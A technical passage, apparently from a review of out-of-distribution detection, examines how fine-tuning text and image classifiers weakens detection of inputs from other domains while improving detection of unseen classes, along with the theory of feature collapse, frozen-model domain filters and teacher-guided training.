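A detector that measures distances between vectors can only detect differences that the vectors encode. Fine-tuning changes the vectors to suit a labelled task, and knowing whether a film review has 20 words or 200 does little to help a classifier tell positive reviews from negative ones. Chen and colleagues measured the effect by running the same detectors on RoBERTa-base before and after fine-tuning, on four pairs of datasets with background shift and four with semantic shift. The table gives their results for Mahalanobis distance.

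| FPR@95, per cent | Pretrained features | Fine-tuned features |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDB | **0.0** | 91.3 |
| IMDB → SST-2 | **1.5** | 47.8 |
| Toxic tweets → Wikipedia comments | **44.4** | 88.5 |
| Wikipedia comments → toxic tweets | **73.7** | 96.3 |
| *Mean, background shift* | **29.9** | 81.0 |
| News Category, unseen classes | 90.1 | **58.2** |
| AG News, unseen classes | 87.6 | **64.1** |
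| ROSTD, unsupported requests | 31.3 | **1.1** |
| CLINC150, unseen intents | 73.3 | **12.3** |
| *Mean, semantic shift* | 70.7 | **33.9** |

(The ID data stand before the arrow, and bold marks the lower value.)

Fine-tuning made detection worse on all four background pairs and better on all four semantic pairs. Nearest-neighbour scoring gave almost the same averages, so the pattern isn't specific to Mahalanobis distance. With SST-2 as ID and IMDB as OOD, the fine-tuned model did little better than random scoring, although IMDB reviews are twelve times as long.

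The low average for pretrained features under background shift comes mainly from the two sentiment pairs. On the toxicity pairs, which compare two kinds of informal online writing, the pretrained features missed 44 and 74 per cent of OOD texts. One half of the table also uses sentiment and toxicity tasks while the other uses topics and intents, so comparing the two columns within a row is safer than comparing the halves.

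Pretrained features do poorly under semantic shift partly because of how Chen and colleagues pooled the text. Their main results use the vector of the start token. When they instead averaged the token vectors of the first and last layers, the mean FPR@95 under semantic shift fell from 70.7 to 47.5 per cent without any training, while under background shift it rose from 29.9 to 36.0 per cent. The trade-off was smaller but remained. BERT-base and RoBERTa-large also showed the trade-off, although their pretrained features had an FPR@95 of about 60 per cent under background shift, twice that of RoBERTa-base.

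### What fine-tuning removes

Chen and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning deletes general information about the text, and they tested this with probes, which are small classifiers that try to predict a property of a text from its vector. If a probe succeeds, the vector contains information about that property. Using checkpoints saved while RoBERTa was learning SST-2, they probed for sentence length and for whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. As training went on, accuracy on SST-2 rose, while the accuracy of both probes and the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews fell.

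The three trends are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it, because many things change together during training. Length is still a good property to probe because it separates SST-2 from IMDB almost by itself, so a detector using vectors that no longer encode length loses the easiest way to tell the two datasets apart.

Chen and colleagues then intervened in the training. If losing pretrained information causes the problem, a method that preserves it should help. They tried three:

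- RecAdam, an optimiser that discourages the weights from drifting away from their pretrained values, reduced the mean under background shift only from 81.0 to 78.4 per cent.
- A learning rate ten times higher for the final layer, which lets that layer adapt so that the rest of the model needs to change less, reduced it to 76.2 per cent.
- Training the final layer alone before fine-tuning the whole model reduced it to 60.3 per cent, but raised the mean under semantic shift from 33.9 to 41.6.

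All three helped, as the explanation predicts, but none came close to the 29.9 per cent of the model before fine-tuning. The most effective one also lost some of the benefit of fine-tuning, which suggests that it mostly traded that benefit for better detection.

### How pretrained features can be near perfect and still fail

The title of a study by Uppaal and colleagues from the same year calls pretrained language models "near perfect" for out-of-domain detection, whereas the other study found an average FPR@95 of 70.7 per cent under semantic shift. But the two studies use that term differently, as noted earlier, and Uppaal and colleagues mostly tested texts from other datasets instead of unseen classes. The results agree fairly well where the two studies tested similar pairs.

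| FPR@95, Mahalanobis distance | Chen, pretrained | Chen, fine-tuned | Uppaal, pretrained | Uppaal, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups → other tasks, mean | 0.0 | 15.8 | 0.2 | 19.2 |
| IMDB → SST-2 | 1.5 | 47.8 | 0.4 | 61.8 |
| News Category, unseen classes | 90.1 | 58.2 | 93.9 | 46.7 |

(The OOD datasets in the first row differ between the studies, and the splits of News Category may differ too.)

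Uppaal and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the vectors cluster. Before fine-tuning, the centres of two 20 Newsgroups topics were on average 1.5 degrees apart, while a typical post lay 4.3 degrees from the centre of its own topic. The topics therefore overlapped in a single cluster. That cluster was well separated from film reviews, but it would also contain posts on any new topic. After fine-tuning for one pass through the training data, the centres were about 91 degrees apart and a typical post lay 20 degrees from the centre of its own topic. An unseen topic can now fall in the gaps between clusters, where a distance score detects it. But the fine-tuned model also tends to place a film review in one of the topic clusters, so the review may end up closer to the ID data than before.

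The "near perfect" result also depends on the ID data. Uppaal and colleagues used either 20 Newsgroups or IMDB as ID in all their out-of-domain tests, and both contain long texts. When Chen and colleagues used SST-2 as ID and short texts from other tasks as OOD, pretrained features had an FPR@95 of 35.8 per cent, which was better than the 48.8 per cent of fine-tuned features but far from zero.

Training only a final layer on top of the frozen pretrained model would preserve its vectors, but Uppaal and colleagues found that this classifier reached only 61 per cent accuracy after 100 epochs, while fine-tuning the whole model reached 86 per cent in ten. They recommend stopping fine-tuning early instead. With 20 Newsgroups as ID and RTE as OOD, the AUROC of one fine-tuned model fell from 95.5 per cent after one epoch to 91.9 after ten. Early stopping suits out-of-domain detection, but further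 training may still help with unseen classes.

### Larger and newer models

Larger models seem to detect unseen classes better, even without fine-tuning. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) tested LLaMA models with up to 65 billion parameters. Without fine-tuning, distance scores were almost perfect on texts from other domains at every model size. They did clearly worse on unseen intents within banking or travel, but improved as the models grew, with a sharp jump at 65 billion parameters. Scores based on class probabilities did poorly because a model without fine-tuning often fails to produce the class names. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also reports that large language models can detect OOD text without fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning on ID data can improve them further.

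Barkley and colleagues challenged the idea that a model needs supervised fine-tuning to detect OOD inputs close to the ID data. In their clearest comparison, with photographs from CIFAR-100 as ID and from CIFAR-10 as OOD, their detector reached an AUROC of 94.3 per cent on a frozen DINOv3 model, close to earlier results from fine-tuned models. Their text results with Qwen3, described earlier, came only from frozen models, so they don't show how fine-tuning would change those vectors.

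Embedding distances can still fail when the unwanted text resembles ordinary text. In *Trust The Typical* (2026), nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis distance on text embeddings typically had an FPR@95 above 80 per cent on safety benchmarks. None of these studies uses a model from 2025 or 2026 to repeat Chen and colleagues' full experiment, which tested both kinds of shift before and after fine-tuning. The evidence for the trade-off in text therefore comes mostly from models with a few hundred million parameters or fewer.

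### A proof that domain information disappears

The most formal explanation comes from research on images. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) considers a classifier trained on data from a single domain, such as X-rays or satellite photographs. The paper divides each input into class features $x_y$, which determine its label $y$, and domain features $x_d$, which identify its domain. This resembles the division of text into semantic and background features. The classifier turns the input into a representation $z$, such as the vector before its final layer.

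The argument uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy $H(z)$ is the average number of bits needed to record $z$, and the mutual information $I(a; b)$ is the number of bits that knowing $a$ reveals about $b$. It is zero when the two are independent. Yang and colleagues treat training as if it minimised the information bottleneck loss

$$\mathcal{L} = I(x; z) - \beta\, I(z; y)$$

The first term penalises the representation for keeping information about the input, the second rewards it for keeping information about the label, and $\beta$ balances the two. They also assume that domain and class features are independent, $I(x_d; x_y) = 0$, and that $z$ is sufficient, which means it retains everything the input reveals about the label. Their theorem states that any sufficient representation that minimises the loss satisfies

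$$I(x_d; z) = 0$$

The original proof considers representations that depend on the class features, the domain features or both, and rules out the last two. A shorter route leads to the same result:

1. All sufficient representations contain the same information about the label, so only the first term of the loss can differ between them. If the network computes $z$ from $x$ without randomness, that term equals $H(z)$.
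2. Identifying the label takes $H(y)$ bits, so $H(z)$ can't be lower than that. A representation that records only the label reaches this minimum.
3. Any other representation with the same loss also has exactly $H(y)$ bits, all of which it needs for the label. So $z$ is a function of the label, which depends only on $x_y$. Since $x_y$ is independent of $x_d$, so is $z$.

Suppose a classifier sorts texts into four equally common topics, so recording the topic takes two bits. If half the texts on every topic use British spelling, recording the spelling takes a third bit. That bit raises the loss by one and doesn't improve any prediction, so the ideal representation leaves the spelling out.

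The theorem describes this ideal, and real networks fall well short of it. By the third step, the ideal representation contains only the label, so a detector would have no more information for detecting unseen classes than for detecting unseen domains. But fine-tuned RoBERTa detects unseen classes better than pretrained RoBERTa does, so its vectors must contain much more than the label.

The theorem also concerns variation within the training data. If every training text is in English, language never varies, so any representation has zero mutual information with it. But a detector depends on how the vector changes when the input is in French. A network could ignore every stylistic difference among its training texts and still produce a very different vector for a French text, because the theorem places no condition on inputs outside the training data.

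Yang and colleagues accept that compression is only partial in practice, and use Fano's inequality to extend the argument. If half of the test inputs come from another domain, and $e$ is the lowest error rate at which one can tell the domain from $z$, the inequality gives

$$I(x_d; z) \geq 1 - H_b(e)$$

where $H_b(e) = -e \log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$. If $z$ contained only 0.1 bits about the domain, any detector would be wrong at least 32 per cent of the time. In the other direction, a detector with an error rate of 5 per cent shows that $z$ contains at least 0.71 bits. But a detector with an error rate of 40 per cent only shows that $z$ contains at least 0.03 bits, and it might contain far more that the detector doesn't use. Success is therefore evidence that domain information survives, whereas failure is weak evidence that it has gone. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments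 don't measure the mutual information directly.

The experiments do show the same trade-off in images as in text. Yang and colleagues used eleven single-domain datasets, holding out a third of the classes in each as in-domain OOD. Handwritten digits, street numbers, everyday photographs and chest X-rays served as out-of-domain OOD. Leaving out one unusual dataset of rocks, nearest neighbours on a frozen DINOv2, an image model pretrained without labels, had an FPR@95 of 0.9 per cent on other domains and 79.7 on unseen classes. After fine-tuning, the figures were 25.4 and 61.9. (Results from this paper and its 2026 successor treat OOD as the positive class. The successor says so, and the two share many of the same figures.)

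The abstract reports an often-repeated FPR@95 of 53 per cent for models trained on medical images and tested against handwritten digits. In the detailed results for slides of colon tissue, however, 53.0 is the softmax score's average FPR@95 over all the other domains, and the figure for digits alone is 38.2.

### Where the variance goes

A few months later the same group gave a geometric account that doesn't require all the domain information to vanish. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, call the problem domain-sensitivity collapse. They divide the covariance of the ID vectors into the spread between class means and the spread within classes:

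$$\Sigma = \Sigma_{\text{between}} + \Sigma_{\text{within}}$$

With $C$ classes, the class means differ along at most $C-1$ directions. If training shrinks the spread within classes, nearly all the remaining variance lies along these directions, even when the vectors have thousands of coordinates. A change of domain that moves inputs in other directions then changes the vectors only slightly.

A linear model shows why training might do this. Let an input be $x = y\,a + s$, where $y$ is 1 or −1, $a$ is the direction that carries the label, and $s$ is variation unrelated to the label. The model computes the representation $z = Ax$, and training penalizes large weights in $A$. Weights that respond to directions other than $a$ increase the penalty without improving the predictions, so the best solution sets them to zero. If a new domain adds a shift $\delta$ at right angles to $a$, the representation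 doesn't change, because $A\delta = 0$.

For deep networks, Yang and colleagues prove upper bounds on how much the scores can differ between ID and OOD inputs. For nearest-neighbour distance the bound is roughly

$$W_1 \leq \varepsilon + 4\tau^2$$

Here $W_1$ is the average distance the scores must move to turn one group's distribution into the other's, $\varepsilon$ measures how much the groups differ inside the class subspace, and $\tau^2$ limits the squared length of the vectors' components outside it. The first step of the proof gives a term in $\tau$ rather than $\tau^2$, which loosens the bound but doesn't change the idea. A similar bound covers softmax and energy scores, because the final layer's output depends mostly on the class subspace.

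A small difference in scores can still be enough for detection, because FPR@95 depends only on the order of the scores. If every ID score lay between 0.001 and 0.002 and every OOD score between 0.003 and 0.004, $W_1$ would be tiny but FPR@95 would be zero. The bound explains why the difference shrinks, but not whether it becomes too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in the scores.

Whether a detector misses the change depends partly on how it measures distance. Suppose ID vectors have a standard deviation of 0.01 along some direction outside the class subspace, and OOD vectors are shifted by 0.05 along it. The shift barely changes Euclidean distance if neighbouring training vectors are already 0.5 apart along the class directions. Mahalanobis distance divides the squared shift by the variance, so the shift adds $0.05^2 / 0.01^2 = 25$ to the score. But implementations often add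 a small constant to every variance to keep the calculation stable, and with a constant of 0.01 the shift adds only about 0.25. Yang and colleagues rely on this constant when they argue that Mahalanobis distance also fails.

They measure the collapse with the effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues after scaling them to sum to one. If the variance is spread evenly over five directions, the effective rank is five. The table shows the effective rank for ResNet-50, an image network that they fine-tuned separately on eight datasets. Its vectors have 2,048 coordinates. The last three columns give FPR@95 on images from other domains.

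| ID images | Training classes | Effective rank | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 | 12.7 | 13.3 | 70.7 |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 31.5 | 79.2 |
| Satellite photographs | 7 | 8.1 | 13.7 | 31.4 | 50.1 |
| Clothing | 7 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 14.9 | 15.8 |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 52.2 | 62.8 | 62.9 |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 4.5 | 30.2 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
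| Waste | 6 | 79.0 | 14.5 | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 70.6 |

On six of the eight datasets, the effective rank is close to the number of classes, as the theory predicts. The vectors don't collapse this way on the other two, waste and rocks. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of images within each class and treat the two datasets as natural controls. But waste and rocks also have two of the three smallest training sets, with about 2,300 and 1,200 images, so the network may have had too little data to compress its vectors.

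The controls give little support to the claim that collapse causes the detection failures. If it did, rocks should be among the easiest datasets, but the network's errors there are the second highest for all three detectors, though nearly tied for energy. A frozen DINOv2 had an FPR@95 of only 7.2 per cent with the same ID images, so the task can be done. Errors by either distance are highest on food and rocks, the two datasets that the network classified least accurately. A poorly trained classifier may therefore explain some of the failures.

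Kidney tissue shows the opposite case. Its vectors have collapsed and energy misclassifies most of the inputs, yet Mahalanobis distance has an FPR@95 of 3.7 per cent on the same vectors. The vectors still contain the domain signal, but in directions that energy does not use. Measurements on the six collapsed datasets support this. In 28 of 30 test splits, OOD vectors had longer components outside the class subspace, on average, than ID vectors did.

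Experiments that change the training provide better evidence for the geometric account. Fine-tuning DINOv2 lowered the effective rank, while FPR@95 tended to rise. Teacher-guided training, which trains the network to retain more of the lost variation, reduced the average FPR@95 of nearest neighbours on ResNet-50 from 35.0 to 22.7 per cent.

### Which assumptions hold for text classifiers?

Many text classifiers are trained on a single domain, such as film reviews or requests to one bank. Because all the training texts share that domain, encoding it doesn't help the model predict their labels.

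Independence between domain and class features is plausible for sentiment, since "movie" appears in both positive and negative reviews, but much less plausible for topics. The words that distinguish a hockey post from a post about computer graphics also help to distinguish both from a recipe, so training a topic classifier is likely to preserve some information about the domain. The theory therefore predicts that fine-tuning harms OOD detection less for topic classifiers. The results of Chen and colleagues fit this prediction. With texts from other tasks as OOD, fine-tuned features had an FPR@95 of 15.8 per cent for 20 Newsgroups and 48.8 per cent for SST-2. But the gap may have other causes, since 20 Newsgroups also has longer texts and ten times as many classes, and more classes leave more directions in the class subspace.

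Neither text study measured effective rank, but the angles that Uppaal and colleagues report allow a rough estimate of how the variance divides within and between classes. For 20 Newsgroups, the spread within classes made up about 95 per cent of the variance before fine-tuning and 12 per cent after one epoch. For IMDB, it fell from over 99 to about 25 per cent. Fine-tuning therefore quickly shifts the variance in text classifiers towards the class directions, although the collapse looks milder than on most of the image datasets, where the within-class share was often below 8 per cent. The image networks also trained for much longer, with 300 epochs for ResNet-50 against ten for RoBERTa. Their training images were randomly cropped and flipped, which makes a network less sensitive to superficial differences, and standard fine-tuning on text has no such step.

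One result on text doesn't fit the theory well. The margin loss of Zhou and colleagues, described earlier, pulls texts of the same class together, which should remove domain information even faster. But in experiments by Chen and colleagues, it reduced the mean FPR@95 under background shift from 81.0 to 51.7 per cent, while a more standard contrastive loss raised it slightly, to 82.6 per cent. The form of the training loss therefore matters as well as how tightly a class clusters.

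The theory also depends on training with class labels. Style and source help predict the next word, so training on that task encourages a model to represent them. This may be why the likelihood ratio between a base model and its fine-tuned version can detect a change of domain so well. But the benefit may be lost when the model is later trained on labels. Uppaal and colleagues continued RoBERTa's word-prediction training on the ID texts before fine-tuning it as a classifier. With IMDB as ID and SST-2 as OOD, the FPR@95 of Mahalanobis distance was 68.3 per cent with this extra step and 61.8 per cent without it.

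## How does a domain filter work with an existing detector?

Fine-tuned features are better than pretrained features for detecting unseen classes, but worse for detecting other domains. A domain filter compares each input with the training data in the pretrained feature space and rejects inputs that seem to come from another domain. An ordinary detector then scores the remaining inputs with the fine-tuned features. All the test results in this section come from images.

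Ding, Pang and Shen (2023) argued in *Background Matters* that image detectors focus on the foreground object and neglect background features such as texture. Yang and colleagues proposed the filter in 2025, partly to test their theorem that fine-tuning removes domain information. If detection fails because of that loss, using features that still contain the information should improve detection. A large improvement would fit the theorem but wouldn't prove it, because it would show only that pretrained features separate domains better than fine-tuned ones.

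### Setting up and running the filter

The method needs a trained classifier with a working detector, the classifier's training images and a frozen pretrained model. Yang and colleagues used a small version of DINOv2 as the frozen model. The procedure has five steps:

1. Pass every training image through the frozen model and store its vector.
2. For each training image, measure the distance to its 50th nearest neighbour among the stored vectors.
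3. Set a threshold $t_d$ that 99 per cent of these distances do not exceed.
4. For a new image $x$, measure the same distance, $d_{50}(x)$, and reject the image as OOD if $d_{50}(x) > t_d$.
5. Otherwise, calculate the detector's usual score $s(x)$ from the fine-tuned features, and reject the image if the score exceeds the detector's own threshold.

If a colon tissue classifier were trained on 46,650 slides, about 467 of them would fall beyond $t_d$. Each vector has 384 coordinates, so storing all the vectors takes about 70 megabytes. The filter needs no labels, and its threshold can be set without OOD images.

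Setting the threshold with the training images would be a mistake in the fine-tuned space. Fine-tuning pulls training images towards their own class, so new images of the same class tend to lie farther out, and the filter would reject more than 1 per cent of them. The frozen model was not trained on the classifier's labels, so new ID images should have about the same distances as the training images, and the filter should reject about 1 per cent of them.

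The design assumes that every ID image belongs to one domain. A filter would add little to a classifier trained on ImageNet, because the 1,000 classes cover animals, vehicles, food and much else, which leaves no narrow domain to check.

### Why not average the two scores?

A developer could instead run a detector on each set of features and average the two scores. Suppose we scale both scores so that ID images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and suppose OOD scores also have a standard deviation of 1. The frozen score averages 5 on other domains but 0 on unseen classes, the same as on known classes. The fine-tuned score averages 1 on other domains and 2 on unseen classes. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the results are as follows.

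| FPR@95, per cent (ID-positive) | Unseen classes | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned score alone | 36 | 74 |
| Frozen score alone | 95 | 0.0 |
| Average of the two | 59 | 0.5 |
| Filter, then fine-tuned score | 40 | 0.3 |

Averaging the two scores works well on inputs from other domains, because a frozen score of 5 dominates the average. On unseen classes the frozen score is noise, and averaging raises the error from 36 to 59 per cent. The filter uses the frozen score only when it is extreme, so it raises the error by only 4 points. The filter also doesn't need the two scores to share a scale, which helps when one is a distance and the other an energy.

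Yang and colleagues similarly expect an average to weaken the score from whichever model is better suited to the input. But they didn't test an averaged score, and another way of combining the scores might do better than a plain average. For example, a developer could convert both scores to ranks among ID images and take the higher rank. That would behave much like the filter, which flags an input if either score is high enough, except that the filter lets the frozen score flag a fixed 1 per cent of ID images.

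### From two decisions to one ranking

To calculate FPR@95 or AUROC, an evaluator needs a single score for each input, whereas the algorithm above ends in a yes or a no. Yang and colleagues don't explain how they turned the two stages into one ranking. The natural way is to place every rejected image above every accepted one:

$$S(x) = \begin{cases} s(x) + B & \text{if } d_{50}(x) > t_d \\ s(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

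where $B$ is larger than any difference between two detector scores.

The colon results can be used to check whether the evaluation worked this way. They use the OOD-positive convention, and the frozen detector alone had an FPR@95 of 0.0 per cent against other domains, so it could catch 95 per cent of images from those domains while flagging almost no colon slides. A filter that rejects 1 per cent of colon slides uses a looser cut-off, so it must also catch at least 95 per cent of those images. If rejected images are ranked above all others, FPR@95 can't be much above 1 per cent, whichever detector runs after the filter.

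The reported figures of 0.2 per cent with nearest neighbours as the detector and 0.7 per cent with ReAct both fit, but the 6.9 per cent with Mahalanobis distance does not. On each of the eight OOD datasets, the filter cut the Mahalanobis error only to between 52 and 58 per cent of its former value, possibly because the software used a fixed $B$ that was too small for this detector. Mahalanobis distances can run into the thousands, so a bonus that easily outweighs an energy score might not outweigh them. Whatever the cause, the published Mahalanobis figures probably understate what a strict filter would achieve.

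### The arithmetic of the error budget

The convention for FPR@95 changes how much a good filter appears to help. Under the ID-positive convention, the system may reject 50 of every 1,000 ID inputs. The filter uses 10 of these rejections and leaves 40 for the detector, which now has to accept 950 of the remaining 990, or 96 per cent instead of 95. Its threshold therefore rises slightly. If the filter passes a share $g$ of the OOD inputs and the detector accepts a share $a$ of those, then

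$$\text{FPR@95} = g \times a$$

For example, if the filter passes 100 of 1,000 OOD inputs and the detector accepts 60 of those, FPR@95 is 6 per cent. On unseen classes the filter passes nearly everything, so $g$ is close to 1 and the system performs slightly worse than the detector alone. The loss is smaller when the filter and the detector reject the same ID inputs.

Under the OOD-positive convention, the system must catch 95 per cent of OOD inputs. Let $q = 1 - g$ be the share of OOD inputs that the filter catches. If $q$ is at least 0.95, the filter alone meets the target, and the error is at most the 1 per cent of ID inputs that it rejects. If $q$ is lower, the detector has to catch a share

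$$\frac{0.95 - q}{1 - q}$$

of the OOD inputs that got through. With $q = 0.90$ this share is half, and with $q = 0.80$ it is three quarters. If the detector has to flag a share $b$ of the remaining ID inputs to manage this, then

$$\text{FPR@95} = 0.01 + 0.99\,b$$

The table applies both formulas to a weak detector, the fine-tuned score from the earlier example on other domains. The calculation assumes that OOD inputs that pass the filter are no harder for the detector than those the filter rejects, which is probably optimistic.

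| OOD inputs the filter catches | FPR@95, ID-positive | FPR@95, OOD-positive |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| 50% | 38.6 | 61.5 |
| 80% | 15.4 | 37.9 |
| 90% | 7.7 | 16.7 |
| 94% | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| 96% | 3.1 | at most 1.0 |

The ID-positive error falls in proportion to the share of OOD inputs that get through the filter. The OOD-positive error stays high for a mediocre filter, then drops sharply as the share of OOD inputs caught approaches 95 per cent. As that share rises from 90 to 96 per cent, the OOD-positive error falls by at least 15 points, while the ID-positive error falls by fewer than five. A modest difference between two filters can therefore look very large or disappear, depending on which class is positive and whether the filters catch more or less than 95 per cent.

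Yang and colleagues call the 1 per cent of ID inputs that the filter rejects a performance cap, because no detector behind it can recover them. This is true of a running system, but the published FPR@95 can be lower, as it is on colon slides (0.2 per cent), because an evaluator can rank the rejected images among themselves and stop before reaching the ID ones.

### Results on images

Yang and colleagues tested the filter on their single-domain datasets, with five random choices of held-out classes for each. They used the default versions of the detectors in Zhang and colleagues' OpenOOD software. The table gives averages over ten datasets, excluding the rock images. Each pair of numbers gives FPR@95 first on unseen classes from the same domain, then on other domains.

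| In-domain / out-of-domain | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with filter | Fine-tuned DINOv2 | Fine-tuned DINOv2 with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 64.4 / 25.8 | 64.3 / 2.5 | 61.9 / 25.4 | 65.2 / 3.2 |
| ReAct | 71.9 / 47.7 | 72.3 / 4.1 | 64.2 / 36.4 | 64.3 / 3.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 59.9 / 16.2 | 60.0 / 11.8 | 62.5 / 18.5 | 62.1 / 2.9 |

A developer who only needs to detect inputs from other domains could use the frozen DINOv2 alone, which has an FPR@95 of 0.9 per cent. Adding the fine-tuned detector makes out-of-domain error slightly worse but reduces in-domain error by up to about 20 points, from 79.7 per cent.

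The filter removed most of the out-of-domain error, except with Mahalanobis distance on ResNet-50. Average in-domain error hardly changed, except with nearest neighbours on the fine-tuned DINOv2, where it rose 3.3 points. Error rose more on some individual datasets. The filter could not improve in-domain detection much, because the frozen model does not mark unseen classes as unusual. Even the best combination in the table had an in-domain FPR@95 of 60 per cent.

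On ResNet-50, adding the filter most improved ReAct, which had been the worst detector without it. Once the filter catches nearly all images from other domains, the detector's performance on those images matters little. The choice of detector can then depend mainly on how well it detects unseen classes, which Mahalanobis distance did best on ResNet-50.

Yoga photographs illustrate the sharp drop in the OOD-positive column above. The frozen detector's FPR@95 on other domains was 1.7 per cent, meaning it had to flag 1.7 per cent of yoga images to catch 95 per cent of images from other domains. If allowed to flag only 1 per cent, the filter would probably catch slightly less than 95 per cent, and the result would then depend on the existing detector. The combined error was 11.4 per cent with nearest neighbours and 22.8 per cent with ReAct. The error didn't jump in this way for clothing images,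 although the frozen detector's FPR@95 was 1.8 per cent there; the filtered detectors had 1.4 and 1.6 per cent. Each figure is an average over eight OOD datasets, so one difficult dataset may account for most of the 1.8.

#### Colon tissue in detail

With colon slides, the unfiltered detectors' results vary widely from one kind of OOD image to another. The softmax score, for example, averages 53.0 per cent, but its results range from 3.3 per cent on chest X-rays to 96.1 per cent on photographs of textures.

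| FPR@95, colon slides as ID | Unseen tissue classes | Chest X-rays | Handwritten digits | Textures | Mean, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen DINOv2 | 67.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ReAct | 39.0 | 41.0 | 45.7 | 74.2 | 61.2 |
| ReAct with filter | 40.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 40.0 | 12.4 | 26.7 | 17.8 | 13.2 |
| Nearest neighbours with filter | 41.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
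| Mahalanobis | 40.8 | 16.7 | 27.7 | 13.2 | 12.5 |
| Mahalanobis with filter | 40.4 | 8.9 | 15.5 | 7.3 | 6.9 |

Yang and colleagues use ReAct's 41.0 per cent on chest X-rays to argue that leading detectors fail even on a nearby medical domain. A pathology system is more likely to receive an X-ray by mistake, for example through mislabelling, than a handwritten digit. But on the same X-rays the plain softmax score had 3.3 per cent and energy had 3.1, so the failure is due more to ReAct than to fine-tuned features in general.

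DINOv2 learned from a huge collection of images that may have included pictures like the OOD test sets, which might explain its success as a filter. Yang and colleagues added the X-rays because they consider both medical domains new to DINOv2, and the frozen model separated them almost perfectly. That is some evidence against this explanation, but it isn't a demanding test, because a tissue slide under a microscope looks nothing like a chest X-ray.

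### When a dozen odd photographs set the threshold

The filter did badly on the dataset that the averages leave out. With rocks as ID, it lowered the out-of-domain FPR@95 on ResNet-50 only from 61.8 to 52.5 per cent for nearest neighbours, from 75.0 to 61.0 for ReAct, and from 44.2 to 39.8 for Mahalanobis distance. The frozen detector alone had an FPR@95 of 6.6 per cent, so the pretrained vectors contained the information that the filter needed.

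The problem was the threshold. For rocks, $t_d$ was often about 1.78, compared with 1.08 for food and 0.47 for colon slides. If the vectors have length one, as in the standard nearest-neighbour detector, two images whose vectors are at right angles are 1.41 apart, so a threshold of 1.78 would let through nearly anything. (Some search software reports squared distances. Right angles would then correspond to 2.0, and the threshold would still be very loose.)

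Yang and colleagues trace the high threshold to outliers among the training images. The collection contains close-up photographs of minerals, but also rock formations in the landscape and a kitchen with a marble worktop, labelled as marble. With about 1,245 training images, the 99th percentile depends on the 12 or so with the largest distances. Using the 50th neighbour probably makes the problem worse. If the collection had 20 kitchen photographs, each would have 19 close neighbours, but its 50th neighbour would be a photograph of something else.

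Lowering the percentile tightens the threshold. The next table shows the effect with nearest neighbours as the detector on ResNet-50.

| Percentile for $t_d$ | ID images the filter rejects | Rocks, out-of-domain FPR@95 | Other ten datasets, out-of-domain FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9th | about 0.1% | 60.1 | 7.7 |
| 99th | about 1% | 52.5 | 2.5 |
| 98th | about 2% | 27.9 | 2.2 |

Setting the threshold at the 98th percentile almost halved the error on rocks, to 27.9 per cent, and raised in-domain error by only one point, to 76.1 per cent. But the filter would then reject about twice as many ordinary rock photographs, and the error on rocks was still far above the frozen detector's 6.6 per cent. If OOD images are the positive class, the filter must reject about 6.6 per cent of rocks to catch 95 per cent of OOD images by itself, which requires a threshold near the 93rd percentile. The 99.9th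 percentile did worse than the 99th on the other datasets too, so even narrow domains seem to contain a few unusual images.

A developer who picks the percentile by comparing these errors needs OOD images, which loses one of the method's advantages. Looking at the training images beyond the threshold would be simpler, since a dataset of this size has only about a dozen. Yang and colleagues suggest checking whether the dataset is a single domain. If the images beyond the threshold are mistakes, the developer can remove them and recalculate $t_d$. If they are legitimate, the domain is wider than it seemed, and a filter is less useful.

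Leaving out rocks makes the averages look somewhat better. With all eleven datasets, the error of nearest neighbours on ResNet-50 falls from 29.1 to 7.1 per cent on other domains, instead of from 25.8 to 2.5. The drop in points is nearly as large, but the remaining error is almost three times as high.

### Teacher-guided training

The filter leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged and runs a second model beside it. Yang and colleagues instead proposed teacher-guided training in 2026, which builds some of the pretrained information into the classifier so that it needs no second model when it runs. The teacher is again a frozen DINOv2, and the classifier is its student.

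The student already learns about classes from their labels, so the method first removes class information from the teacher's vectors. Let $u(x)$ be the teacher's vector for a training image, $\mu$ the average of all such vectors, and $U$ a matrix whose columns are the class averages minus $\mu$. The matrix

$$P = U(U^\top U + \epsilon I)^{-1}U^\top$$

projects a vector onto the directions in which the class averages differ, and the small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the inverse stable. Subtracting this projection leaves a residual:

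$$r(x) = (I - P)(u(x) - \mu)$$

For example, suppose the teacher's vectors have two coordinates. The first separates granite from marble, with class averages of (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and the second varies with the lighting. A photograph at (3.4, 0.8) has a residual of about (0, 0.8), which reflects the photograph's above-average brightness but not the type of rock.

During training, a small extra network $h$ tries to predict the residual from the student's own vector $z$. The loss adds a penalty for pointing in the wrong direction to the usual classification loss:

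$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \cos\big(h(z),\, r(x)\big)\right]$$

with $\lambda = 1$ in the main experiments. A student trained on labels alone has no reason to represent lighting, but now it needs to do so to make the prediction. When a photograph from another domain arrives, it should move the student's vector in directions that ordinary fine-tuning would have suppressed. The developer discards the teacher and the extra network after training and can use any standard detector on the student's vectors.

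#### What the training gained

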